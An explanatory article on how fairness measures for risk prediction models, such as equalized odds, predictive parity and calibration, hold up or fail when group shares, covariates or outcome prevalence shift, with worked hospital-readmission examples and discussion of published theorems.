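# Fairness of risk prediction under demographic and subpopulation shift

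## What is a fair risk prediction, and how can a population shift?

A risk prediction model is a formula that uses a person's records to estimate how likely some outcome is. Hospitals use such models to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, courts use them to estimate the chance of rearrest, and lenders use them to estimate the chance of default. Researchers in algorithmic fairness ask whether a model treats groups, such as men and women or richer and poorer patients, alike in some measurable sense. They usually check this on people from the same population that supplied the training data. Institutions then use the model on other people, in another town or some years later.

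A hospital might build a readmission model on its 2019 patients and still use it in 2026. In 2019, half its patients came from low-income households, but a nearby clinic has since closed and the share is now 80%. The staff compared the two income groups in 2019 and were satisfied that the model was fair. Whether they can still rely on that comparison depends on which measure of fairness they used and what else changed along with the patients' incomes.

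### Scores, thresholds and errors

The model gives each patient a risk score R between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of a return to hospital within 30 days. The outcome Y is 1 for a patient who does return and 0 for one who does not. X denotes the features the model uses (age, diagnoses, earlier stays), and A denotes the patient's group. Because staff either phone a patient after discharge or don't, the hospital picks a threshold t and flags everyone with R ≥ t for a call. A flagged patient has Ŷ = 1.

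Three rates describe how this goes in a group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share flagged among patients who return. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among patients who do not. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of the whole group who return. Here are some invented round numbers for the hospital in 2019:

| | Low-income | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
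| Patients who return (prevalence) | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Returning patients flagged (TPR) | 120 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Non-returning patients flagged (FPR) | 160 (20%) | 180 (20%) |
| All patients flagged | 280 (28%) | 240 (24%) |
| Share of flagged patients who return | 43% | 25% |

Real differences in prevalence tend to be smaller than this. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports readmission rates of 12.8% for Black patients and 11.1% for White patients in Maryland, and 17.1% and 13.9% in Florida. The LACE index, one of the scores it covers, classified 18.6% of Black patients and 12.9% of White patients in Maryland as high risk, a gap more than three times as large as the gap in actual readmission rates.

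### Five measures of fairness

Each measure below compares any two groups a and b. The fairness gap is the difference between the two sides.

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=b). The model flags the same share of each group. The hospital misses it by four points, 28% against 24%.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, A=b). Among patients who return, the model catches the same share of each group. The hospital meets it, at 60%.
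- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, A=b) for both y=1 and y=0. This is equal opportunity plus equal false positive rates. The hospital meets this too.
- Predictive parity: P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, A=b). A flag means the same thing in each group. The hospital fails badly, 43% against 25%.
- Calibration within groups: P(Y=1 ∣ R=r, A=a) = r for every score r and every group a. Of the low-income patients with a score of 0.3, 30% return, and likewise in the other group. The table has flags but no scores, so it cannot settle this one.

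*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in response to two problems with demographic parity. First, a hospital could satisfy demographic parity by flagging the right patients in one group and random patients in the other, as long as it flagged the same percentage of each. Second, a perfect model violates demographic parity when prevalence differs between groups. If prevalence were 20% among low-income patients and 10% among the rest, the model would flag those percentages. A perfect model always satisfies equalized odds.

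Which gap matters most depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. At the hospital they get help, so a low true positive rate (TPR) means that people who needed a call never got one. In court they can get a harsher penalty, so the people wrongly flagged have reason to complain. Needs also differ between hospitals. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* recommends calibration where some ethnic groups already wait much longer for a bed, since a miscalibrated score would move a group up or down the queue. Low false negative rates (one minus the TPR) in every group protect against a different problem, in which a hospital wrongly sends patients from one group home more often than those from another.

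Predictive parity and calibration look alike and are easy to confuse. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, pointed out, because the scores above the threshold may spread out differently in each group. Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If every flagged patient in one group scores exactly 0.3, while in the other group half score 0.3 and half 0.7, then 30% of flagged patients return in one group and 50% in the other, with perfect calibration in both. (Chouldechova's own definition of calibration is looser than the one above: a score must go with the same rate in each group, but that rate need not equal the score.)

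Two other common terms are "sufficiency" and "separation". *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) defines sufficiency as Y being independent of A given R, and separation as R being independent of A given Y. Sufficiency is calibration in the looser sense, and separation gives equalized odds at every threshold.

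### Why a model cannot satisfy all of them

When prevalence differs between groups, the measures conflict. Suppose the score is calibrated in both groups, so that the average score in each group equals its prevalence p. Let u be the average score of patients who return and v the average score of those who do not. Equalized odds, in its version for scores, requires u and v to be the same in both groups. Calibration gives pu + (1−p)v = p, or v/(1−u) = p/(1−p). Since p/(1−p) differs between the groups, u and v can be the same in both only if u = 1 and v = 0, which means the model never errs. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves this and shows that meeting the conditions approximately takes nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalence. For flags instead of scores, Chouldechova uses the identity FPR = p/(1−p)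 × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR, where PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If the hospital wanted a PPV of 25% in both groups and kept the TPR at 60%, its false positive rate for low-income patients would have to rise from 20% to 45%. Demographic parity similarly conflicts with equalized odds because the share flagged, p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR, changes with p unless the model is no better than chance.

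The best-known dispute about a risk score involved this conflict between fairness measures. Journalists at ProPublica used data from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable White defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's version of the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. At those rates, the identity implies that if PPV and TPR are equal across the two groups, the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. A better formula would not have removed the conflict, and someone still had to decide which measure to give up.

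### What can change between two populations

Every measure above compares rates in a population, so the result depends on the population as well as the model. If the population changes, a formula that met one of these measures in 2019 can fail it in 2026, even with the same threshold.

Statisticians describe a population by its joint distribution P(X, Y, A), which gives how common each combination of features, outcome and group is. The source population is the one that the hospital used to build and test the model (2019), and the target population is the one it uses the model on (2026). If everything about the joint distribution may change, source data are no guide at all to the target. So each theoretical result assumes that some part of it stays put. There are several ways to cut it into parts:

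P(X, Y, A) = P(A) · P(X, Y ∣ A) = P(X, A) · P(Y ∣ X, A) = P(A) · P(Y ∣ A) · P(X ∣ Y, A)

The kinds of shift differ in which part moves. In the table, S stands for whatever label divides people into subpopulations.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | P(S) | P(X, Y ∣ S) |
| Demographic shift | P(A) | P(X, Y ∣ A) |
| Covariate shift | P(X, A) | P(Y ∣ X, A) |
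| Within-group prevalence shift | P(Y ∣ A) | P(X ∣ Y, A) |
| Concept shift | P(Y ∣ X, A) | nothing in particular |

Under a pure demographic shift, only the proportions of the groups change. The hospital has more low-income patients, but they have the same mix of illnesses as the low-income patients of 2019 and return just as often. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses this kind of shift to redefine demographic parity. If π is the low-income share, the hospital flags (24 + 4π)% of all its patients: 26% in 2019 and 27.2% in 2026. This rate can change by at most four points, between a hospital with no low-income patients and one with only low-income patients, and that maximum equals the demographic parity gap. By their definition, a model is fair if its overall flag rate does not depend on the mix of groups.

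Covariate shift also allows patients within each group to be older or sicker than before, as long as patients with the same chart and group have the same risk in both years. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) give the example of two areas where different numbers of women apply for loans, but the chance of repayment given an applicant's full record is the same in both.

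Under within-group prevalence shift, more patients in a group return than in 2019, but returning and non-returning patients each look the way they did then. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) starts from a case much like the running example, in which a hospital trains a model on 2019 data and by 2023 the disease has become much more common in one group but not in another. The assumption that patients with a given outcome look the same over time suits diagnosis better than it suits many other tasks, because a disease tends to produce the same symptoms however many people have it.

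Concept shift occurs if, for example, the hospital starts sending nurses to patients' homes, so that a patient with the same chart now has a lower risk than before. We cannot tell from the old data how much lower.

Subpopulation shift is the general term, and its meaning depends on the choice of S. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) defines S as either the group alone or the group together with the outcome. The second definition covers training data in which, for instance, positive cases from a disadvantaged group are typical but scarcer than in reality. The paper also requires only the model's average loss within each subpopulation to stay fixed, whereas the table requires the whole distribution of features and outcomes to stay fixed. *Change is Hard* (2023) adds the case in which a subpopulation is missing from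 the source and appears only in the target. Importance weighting, which counts each source example in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the target, cannot correct for this because the source has no examples of that subpopulation to weight.

### How the shifts nest

The rows of the table overlap. Demographic shift is subpopulation shift with S = A. Within-group prevalence shift is subpopulation shift with S = (A, Y), because P(X ∣ Y, A) stays fixed while the proportions of each group-and-outcome combination change.

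Demographic shift is also a special case of covariate shift if the group A is among the features. Demographic shift doesn't change P(X, Y ∣ A), so it doesn't change P(X ∣ A) either, which is the sum of P(X, Y ∣ A) over the two outcomes. Their ratio, P(Y ∣ X, A) = P(X, Y ∣ A) / P(X ∣ A), also stays the same. A method that works under every covariate shift therefore works under demographic shift too. The converse doesn't hold, because covariate shift can also change P(X ∣ A).

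Many models do not use the group, sometimes because the law forbids it, and then the argument does not hold. Such a model depends on P(Y ∣ X), which averages over the groups: P(Y ∣ X) = Σ P(Y ∣ X, A=a) · P(A=a ∣ X). For example, a chart might be equally common in both income groups, with 30% of the low-income patients who have it returning and 15% of the others. In 2019, when the groups are equal in size, 22.5% of patients with this chart return. In 2026, when 80% of patients are low-income, 27% do. The risk within each group is the same, but P(Y ∣ X) has risen, so the demographic shift causes a concept shift for a model that does not use income.

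Assuming also that Y is independent of A given X rules this out. Under this assumption, the group adds no information about the outcome once the chart is known. Kleinberg and colleagues build the assumption into their model and remark that it loses no generality because the features may themselves reveal the group. That is true, but it amounts to putting the group back among the features. Pfohl and colleagues compare several ways in which groups can differ within one population. Among the settings without selection, the independence holds in only one, where the groups have different features but the same relation between features and outcome. In the others, the best model without the group is not the best model for each group. A hospital with a group-blind model should check this assumption on its 2019 data, where it has the outcomes, before it relies on any theorem about covariate shift.

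Covariate shift and within-group prevalence shift, on the other hand, are nearly incompatible. Suppose prevalence among low-income patients rises from 20% to 30% while P(X ∣ Y, A) stays fixed. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a return rise by the same factor, about 1.7, for every low-income patient, so a patient whose risk was 30% now has a risk of 42%. This changes P(Y ∣ X, A), which covariate shift requires to stay fixed. Both assumptions can hold together only if prevalence stays the same or the features predict the outcome perfectly. So a hospital cannot apply a theorem that assumes covariate shift and one that assumes a prevalence shift to the same change. Which assumption it chooses matters because equalized odds, for example, still holds after a within-group prevalence shift but can fail under covariate shift.

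Terms vary between papers. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, use "label shift" when overall prevalence changes and P(X ∣ Y, A) does not, and they note that "concept shift" now also covers changes in conditional distributions other than P(Y ∣ X, A). *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) adds "dependence shift", a change in the association between outcome and group. Its table lists both what changes and something that stays fixed for dependence shift, but only a change in P(X) for covariate shift and only a change in P(A) for demographic shift. Under that notation, nearly any change in a hospital's patients is a covariate shift, and no theorem follows from it because the proofs rely on what stays fixed.

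Barrainkua and colleagues also judge that most real-world shifts are compound, with several parts of the distribution changing at once. A steady overall outcome rate does not rule out such a shift. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, found that the 30-day readmission rate in 2020 was little different from that of 2016 to 2019, while the number of readmissions fell by 10.2%. Fewer people were admitted to hospital in 2020, and those who were may have differed from the patients admitted in earlier years.

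### Three things that go by the name of guarantee

Strictly, a fairness guarantee is a proof that the fairness gap in the target population stays below a limit if certain assumptions hold. Researchers use "guarantee" for three kinds of result, each of which would give a hospital something quite different.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives an upper bound on the fairness gap that any existing model could have after a shift, given its gap in the source population and a limit on how far each group's distribution can move. The method does not change the model, so if the bound is very large, the sensible course for a hospital is not to deploy it. The hospital also has to supply the limit on the shift, which it may not know.

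Another approach is to train a model to be fair in the target population. Rezaei and colleagues use source patients with known outcomes and target patients whose outcomes are still unknown. Their method trains a model against a worst-case guess at the missing outcomes and adds a penalty for unfairness under that guess. The hospital gets a new model that is quite possibly fairer. But the penalty is only one term in a trade-off and does not limit the size of the true fairness gap, so the method does not strictly guarantee fairness, although the paper describes its task as providing a guarantee.

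The last is a test that the model must pass before release. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure in which the user sets a fairness limit and a range of group shares that the target might have. The procedure trains a candidate model, computes a high-confidence upper bound on its unfairness across that range, and releases the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The groups whose shares change can differ from the groups that the hospital wants to protect. For example, the hospital can ask for fairness between men and women while the racial mix of its patients changes.

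This test guarantees that the procedure releases an unfair model with probability at most δ, say 5%. The probability is over all the training sets the hospital might have drawn, and a refusal to release a model counts as fair. If the procedure refuses 90 times in 100 and releases 5 fair models and 5 unfair ones, it meets the guarantee even though half the models it releases are unfair. A procedure that always refuses would also meet the guarantee, so Giguere and colleagues also measure how often theirs returns a usable model.

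## Which fairness measures survive a change in group sizes or outcome rates?

If a shift changes only the group shares, or only the outcome rates within groups, a few lines of algebra show which fairness gaps stay the same. A hospital needs no guarantee for those gaps. Whether a gap stays the same depends on the fairness measure and on whether the hospital keeps its old threshold.

### When only the group shares change

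In the running example, the low-income share rises from 50% to 80% while P(X, Y ∣ A) stays fixed. With the same model and threshold, the joint distribution of scores, flags and outcomes within each group also stays fixed. All five fairness measures compare a quantity within one group with the same quantity in another, so none of the gaps can change. The hospital still flags 60% of returning patients in each group, and the predictive parity gap is still 18 points.

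Chen and colleagues define disparity in general terms, as a comparison of the groups' outcome distributions that ignores the groups' sizes. They prove that such a disparity can change only if the distribution within at least one group changes.

An audit in 2026 may still give a different answer if it compares a group with the whole population instead of with another group, or if its sample is small. The hospital flags 28% of low-income patients, against 26% of all patients in 2019 and 27.2% in 2026, so the gap between low-income patients and all patients shrinks from 2 points to 0.8 although the model treats everyone as before. If the hospital has 2,000 patients in 2026, only 400 are from the better-off group and about 40 of those return. A true positive rate estimated from 40 people has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the measured gap may well be far from zero when the true gap is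 zero.

### Fairness between men and women when the racial mix changes

The argument fails if the groups whose shares change are not the groups the hospital compares. In the case that Giguere and colleagues allow for, the hospital compares women with men while the racial mix changes and the data within each race stay fixed. The false positive rate for women is then an average over races:

FPR(women) = Σ P(race r ∣ woman, Y=0) · FPR(women of race r)

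The rates on the right stay the same, but the weights change. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1 for women of race 1, 0.3 for women of race 2, and 0.2 for men of either race. Suppose also that the sex ratio and the prevalence are the same in both races, so the weights are the shares of the two races.

| Race 1 / race 2 | Women's FPR | Men's FPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
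| 20% / 80% | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The model was unfair to women of both races from the start. Its false positive rate was too low for women of race 1 and too high for women of race 2, and the two errors happened to cancel at a 50/50 mix. A hospital that had compared the rates for all four combinations of race and sex would have seen this in 2019. Those four rates stay the same after the shift, so the hospital can use them to calculate the gap for any future mix.

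Women's overall false positive rate is the average of the rates for each race, weighted by each race's share of the women who do not return. If 10% of women of race 1 and 30% of women of race 2 return, then at a 20/80 mix of the two races, women of race 2 make up 76% of the non-returning women, not 80%, and women's false positive rate is 0.25. Men's and women's overall rates can differ even if their rates are equal within each race. This can happen when women are more often of race 2 than men are, because the two averages then use different weights.

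### Programmes with a fixed number of places

Many programmes have no fixed threshold. If the hospital has only enough nurses to phone 10% of its patients, it phones the 10% with the highest scores. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) calls this share the capacity c.

Let π be the share of patients in group a, and let S_a(t) and S_b(t) be the shares of each group that score at least t. The threshold has to fill the places exactly:

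π · S_a(t) + (1−π) · S_b(t) = c

If π changes and c does not, t generally has to move. Differentiating gives

dt/dπ = (S_a(t) − S_b(t)) / (π · f_a(t) + (1−π) · f_b(t)),

where f_a and f_b are the densities of the scores in each group. The denominator is positive, so the threshold rises as the higher-scoring group grows. It stays put only if S_a(t) = S_b(t), which is demographic parity at the cut-off.

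Here are some invented figures per 1,000 patients in each group, with scores that are roughly calibrated:

| | Low-income | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return | 200 | 100 |
| Score of 0.5 or more | 140, of whom 90 return | 60, of whom 45 return |
| Score of 0.6 or more | 115, of whom 76 return | 40, of whom 34 return |

In 2019 the two groups are equal in size. A cut-off of 0.5 selects 14% of low-income patients and 6% of the others, or 10% of all patients, which is as many as the nurses can phone. The hospital catches 45% of returning patients in each group, so equal opportunity holds. In 2026 low-income patients make up 80% of the total, and the old cut-off would select 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 6% = 12.4% of patients. The hospital raises the cut-off to 0.6, which selects 0.8 × 11.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 10%. It now catches 38% of returning low-income patients and 34% of the others, so equal opportunity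 no longer holds. The gap in predictive parity also grows, from 11 points to 19. Patients who score between 0.5 and 0.6 would have been called in 2019 but are not called in 2026, because the mix of patients has changed.

Some health programmes set thresholds to select a fixed share of patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examines a score that a health system uses to choose patients for extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile qualify automatically, and doctors consider those above the 55th. The scores at those percentiles change when the patients change. The Duke health system set its readmission threshold to select the top 25% because staff thought they could help that many, according to *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2020). Its software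 needed a fixed numerical threshold, so staff had to keep checking whether it still selected a quarter of patients. Under a demographic shift, a system like Duke's keeps the same fairness gaps while the threshold stays fixed, but its workload changes. Resetting the threshold may then change the gaps.

This can happen even when groups have the same average risk. If a hospital has fuller records for one group, the model can identify that group's riskiest members more accurately, and the group's scores vary more. In a simulation by Bachmat and Livni Navon, the group with more varied scores gets a large majority of the places when there are places for only 1% of people. As places become scarcer, their allocation depends more on the very highest scores, where groups can differ most.

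One remedy is to give each group its own quota. If the hospital phones the top 10% within each income group, each group's threshold depends only on that group's scores, and the total is 10% whatever the mix of groups. Demographic parity then holds, and the other gaps stay fixed as the mix changes. But the hospital must use income to decide whom to phone, and it may pass over sicker patients in one group for healthier ones in the other. Enforcing equal opportunity under a strict limit can have far worse effects. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that in extreme cases nearly all the places go to a group about which the model has almost no information.

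### When the outcome becomes more common in one group

Now suppose the threshold is fixed again, but prevalence changes within a group. Asiaee and Aryan analyse this case under the assumption that P(X ∣ Y, A) stays fixed. Equalized odds then survives, and the proof takes one line. Write P for the source and P′ for the target, and let 1[·] be 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For each outcome y and group a,

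P′(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, A=a) = Σₓ 1[R(x,a) ≥ t] · P′(x ∣ y, a) = Σₓ 1[R(x,a) ≥ t] · P(x ∣ y, a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, A=a)

The middle step is the assumption. Setting y = 1 shows that the true positive rate stays the same, and setting y = 0 shows the same for the false positive rate. Any gaps between groups in these rates therefore also stay the same, whether they were zero or 5 points. This holds even if the group shares change at the same time or each group has its own threshold. Chen and colleagues noted the same invariance in 2022. The invariance fails for a programme with a fixed number of places, because higher prevalence pushes more people over the old threshold and the programme has to raise it.

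The other measures depend on prevalence. The flagging rate averages the TPR and the FPR, weighted by the group's prevalence π:

flagging rate = π · TPR + (1−π) · FPR

The positive predictive value is the part of this that comes from people with the outcome:

PPV = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1−π) · FPR)

In a hypothetical example, two groups each start with a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and a prevalence of 10%. Prevalence then rises to 20% in one group.

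| Prevalence | Flagging rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50 |

Before the shift, every gap between groups is zero. Afterward, the gap is 6 points for demographic parity and 19 for predictive parity, while equalized odds still holds exactly. Calibration also fails in the group whose prevalence has changed.

The PPV changes faster because it is not linear in prevalence. The slope of the flagging rate is TPR − FPR, which is 0.6 here, so each extra point of prevalence adds 0.6 points. The slope of the PPV is TPR × FPR divided by the square of the flagging rate. This is about 2.4 points per point of prevalence when prevalence is 10%, but only about 0.6 when it is 50%. A shift in prevalence therefore disrupts predictive parity most when the outcome is rare.

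Equalized odds survives partly because it does not depend on how many people have the outcome. In the group whose prevalence doubled, the model still misses 20% of those who need help, but that is now 40 in every 1,000 group members, up from 20. A hospital that reports only an equal opportunity gap would report no change.

### Can demographic parity or predictive parity survive by luck?

Demographic parity can survive if the changes in the two groups happen to balance. Asiaee and Aryan prove an impossibility theorem that limits when this can happen. Write Δ for TPR − FPR in a group, which measures how well the flags separate people with the outcome from people without it. Suppose a rule satisfies demographic parity at prevalences π₀ and π₁ in the two groups, and again at π₀′ and π₁′, and at least one prevalence has changed. Then either Δ is zero in both groups, so the flags are useless, or

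(π₀′ − π₀) / (π₁′ − π₁) = Δ₁ / Δ₀

The proof starts from the flagging rate, which is FPR + πΔ. Parity before the shift means FPR₀ + π₀Δ₀ = FPR₁ + π₁Δ₁, and parity afterwards means the same equation holds with the new prevalences, π₀′ and π₁′. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (π₀′ − π₀)Δ₀ = (π₁′ − π₁)Δ₁. This form is more useful than the ratio because it also covers a change in only one group. In that case, parity holds after the shift only if Δ = 0 in the group that changed, meaning that flags are equally common among its members with and without the outcome.

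Prevalence has to change by the same number of percentage points in both groups if the flags work equally well in each, or by half as much in one group if they work twice as well there. The way diseases or crimes spread makes neither pattern likely.

If prevalence changes by the same ratio in each group, demographic parity is preserved only if the groups' false positive rates (FPRs) are also equal. The paper also remarks that equal ratios are enough on their own, which is wrong in general. Suppose prevalence is 10% in the first group, with a TPR of 0.86 and an FPR of 0.26, and 20% in the second, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. The model flags 32% of each group. If prevalence doubles in both, it flags 38% of the first group and 44% of the second.

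For predictive parity, Asiaee and Aryan prove a similar theorem but leave the exception as an unspecified "nonlinear constraint". Odds make it simple. The formula for the PPV is equivalent to

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The ratio of TPR to FPR does not change. If predictive parity holds before the shift and each group has some false positives, parity therefore holds afterwards exactly when the odds of the outcome grow by the same factor in both groups. For example, if prevalence rises from 10% to 20% in one group, the odds grow by a factor of 2.25, so a group that started at 20% would have to reach 36% to preserve parity. The theorem lists equal ratios of TPR to FPR as a separate exception, but predictive parity can fail even then. In the worked example, both groups have a ratio of 4, yet their positive predictive values differ by 19 points.

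### Do people with the same outcome still look the same?

All of this assumes that P(X ∣ Y, A) stays fixed. Asiaee and Aryan report that the equalized odds gap in their synthetic data stayed near 0.03 while the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. But they generated those data with P(X ∣ Y, A) fixed, and they resampled a real census dataset to keep it fixed there too. The experiments confirm the algebra but don't test whether the assumption holds in hospitals or courts.

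It matters how prevalence rises. Consider a group of 300 people. The model flags 100 of them, who each have a 40% risk, and not the other 200, who each have a 10% risk. Sixty people, or 20%, have the outcome. Prevalence could then reach 30% in several ways:

| | Before | More cases, same profiles | More high-risk people | Extra cases at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 67% | 67% | 89% | 53% |
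| FPR | 25% | 25% | 57% | 25% |
| Flagging rate | 33% | 38% | 67% | 33% |
| PPV | 40% | 53% | 40% | 48% |

The "More cases, same profiles" column shows the within-group prevalence shift. The next column shows a covariate shift, in which the number of high-risk people doubles to 200 but each person's risk depends on their features as before. In the last column, an eighth of the people who would not have had the outcome now have it, whatever their features. Prevalence rises by the same amount in all three columns, but if a second group stays unchanged, the gap in true positive rates is 0, 22 and 14 points respectively.

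In medicine, which column is likely to apply depends on what the model predicts. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that this follows from the direction of cause and effect. A diagnostic model infers a disease from the symptoms it causes, so P(X ∣ Y) can stay fixed when the disease becomes more common. A prognostic model predicts a future event from contributing causes, such as age and cholesterol, so P(Y ∣ X) can stay fixed when the patient population gets older, but P(X ∣ Y) changes. Readmission is a future event, so the hospital in the running example should expect results closer to the "high-risk people" column and shouldn't rely on equalized odds continuing to hold.

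Van Amsterdam tests the idea on 1,170 attempts to validate 342 cardiovascular models on new patients. The study measures AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. AUC would stay fixed if P(X ∣ Y) did. The relative change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations tested diagnostic models. A fairness claim would also require splitting patients by group, which the study did not do.

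Even diagnosis often violates the assumption. Many diagnostic models use age or other risk factors, which are not effects of the disease. And many diseases are a matter of degree, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. A person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at or above 7.0 mmol/L, and a test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people near that line. If glucose rises throughout a group, more people cross the line, but those who have the disease are now further above it on average, and those who don't are closer to it. The true positive rate and the false positive rate therefore both rise. In their simulations, each rate changes by as much as 30% as prevalence changes. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity (one minus the false positive rate) fell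 by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each extra point of prevalence. An infection that spreads to more people without making any case more severe fits the assumption much better than a gradual rise in blood sugar.

The case for the assumption is weaker in criminal justice. Asiaee and Aryan list recidivism among their examples, but rearrest, like readmission, is a future event predicted from earlier circumstances. Rearrest also depends on policing. If officers start arresting more people in one group's neighbourhoods, some of those newly arrested will have records like those of people who used to avoid arrest. The "extra cases at random" column is an extreme version, in which the true positive rate falls from 67% to 53%. The new arrests then lengthen people's records, which changes the features of the next set of defendants. Asiaee and Aryan use the COMPAS data, but they divide it to simulate a drift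 in prevalence, so their results don't show how real rearrest data change over time. There seems to be no published field test of the assumption on such data.

The proof for equalized odds assumes only that the scores, not all the features, keep the same distribution among people with a given outcome and group. A court or hospital with outcomes from two past years can partly test this. For example, hospital staff can compare the scores of returning low-income patients in the two years, then do the same for the other three combinations of outcome and income group. Chen and colleagues examined which variables shift in US census data used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. Between states, several features, including race and hours worked, were much more likely to have shifted than the outcome. Within states between 2014 and 2018, the outcome was more likely to have shifted than any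 feature. An assumption that suits the same hospital a few years later may therefore be a poor one for a hospital in another state.

Steady true and false positive rates support the assumption only if prevalence changed between the two years. As van Amsterdam points out, if a model's error rates and calibration both stay the same, the two populations were probably too alike to test the assumption.

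## Do predicted risks still match real rates in each group?

Some decisions use the score itself as a probability, rather than just a flag for whether it is above a threshold. Lenders do this when they set interest rates by the chance of default, and a hospital might do it to choose which patients to visit at home. Suppose a visit costs the hospital $300 and cuts a patient's risk of returning by a tenth, and each return costs $15,000. A visit to a patient with risk r then saves 0.1 × r × $15,000 on average, which is more than the visit costs if r is above 20%. If a score of 20% means a real rate of 20% in one group and 36% in another, the hospital will skip some patients whose visits would have saved more than they cost, all of them in the second group.

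Calibration within groups prevents this. Theorems about error rates don't cover it, and Maity and colleagues' theory of subpopulation shift excludes it.

### When the mix of groups changes

A pure demographic shift changes the mix of groups but not the rates within them, so a model that is calibrated within each group stays calibrated there. It is also calibrated overall after the shift. For example, if 30% of the patients who score 0.3 return in each group, 30% of the patients with that score return in any mix of the groups.

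If a hospital checked calibration only for all patients together, a change in the mix of patients can make its scores wrong. For example, a score of 0.3 matches the overall return rate if 40% of the low-income patients with that score return, 20% of the others do, and the two groups are the same size. If low-income patients become the majority at that score, more than 30% of patients return and the score is too low.

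### When the patients within a group change

Covariate shift can break calibration inside a group, because people with the same score may have different true risks. Suppose the model has each patient's diagnosis but gives it too little weight, so that these two types of low-income patient all score 0.3:

| Low-income patients who score 0.3 | True risk | Share in 2019 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
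| Heart failure | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Other illnesses | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Share who return | | 30% | 40% |

Nobody's risk has changed, but the score is now 10 points too low. If the better-off patients stay as they were, a score of 30% corresponds to a real rate of 30% for them and 40% for the other group.

A model that gave every patient their exact risk, P(Y=1 ∣ X, A), could not fail in this way, because everyone who scored 0.3 would have a risk of 0.3. Pfohl and colleagues show that such a model stays calibrated within groups if only features, or only group membership, determined who got into the training data. Under covariate shift, calibration therefore fails because of errors the model already made in the source population, where they cancelled out. If the model had no access to the diagnosis, the table would be the same, but the change would count as a concept shift and better training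 could not prevent it.

### When the outcome becomes more common

Within-group prevalence shift breaks calibration even for the ideal model. Let π be the group's prevalence in the source and π′ its prevalence in the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with score r returns are the group's prevalence odds times P(R=r ∣ Y=1, A=a) / P(R=r ∣ Y=0, A=a). That ratio stays fixed under this shift, so if the score was calibrated in the source, the correct score r′ in the target satisfies

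r′/(1−r′) = r/(1−r) × [π′/(1−π′)] / [π/(1−π)]

Take a score of 20% when prevalence rises from 10% to 20%. The group's odds grow by a factor of 2.25, so the patient's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5625, which is a risk of 36%. Other scores move by different amounts:

| Old score | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 11% | 36% | 69% | 90% |

In a logistic regression, the right correction adds a constant (here about 0.81) to the log-odds of everyone in the group, so the ranking of patients within the group stays the same. Doubling the scores because prevalence has doubled would raise a 20% risk to 40% instead of 36%, and would give the patient at 80% an impossible risk of 160%.

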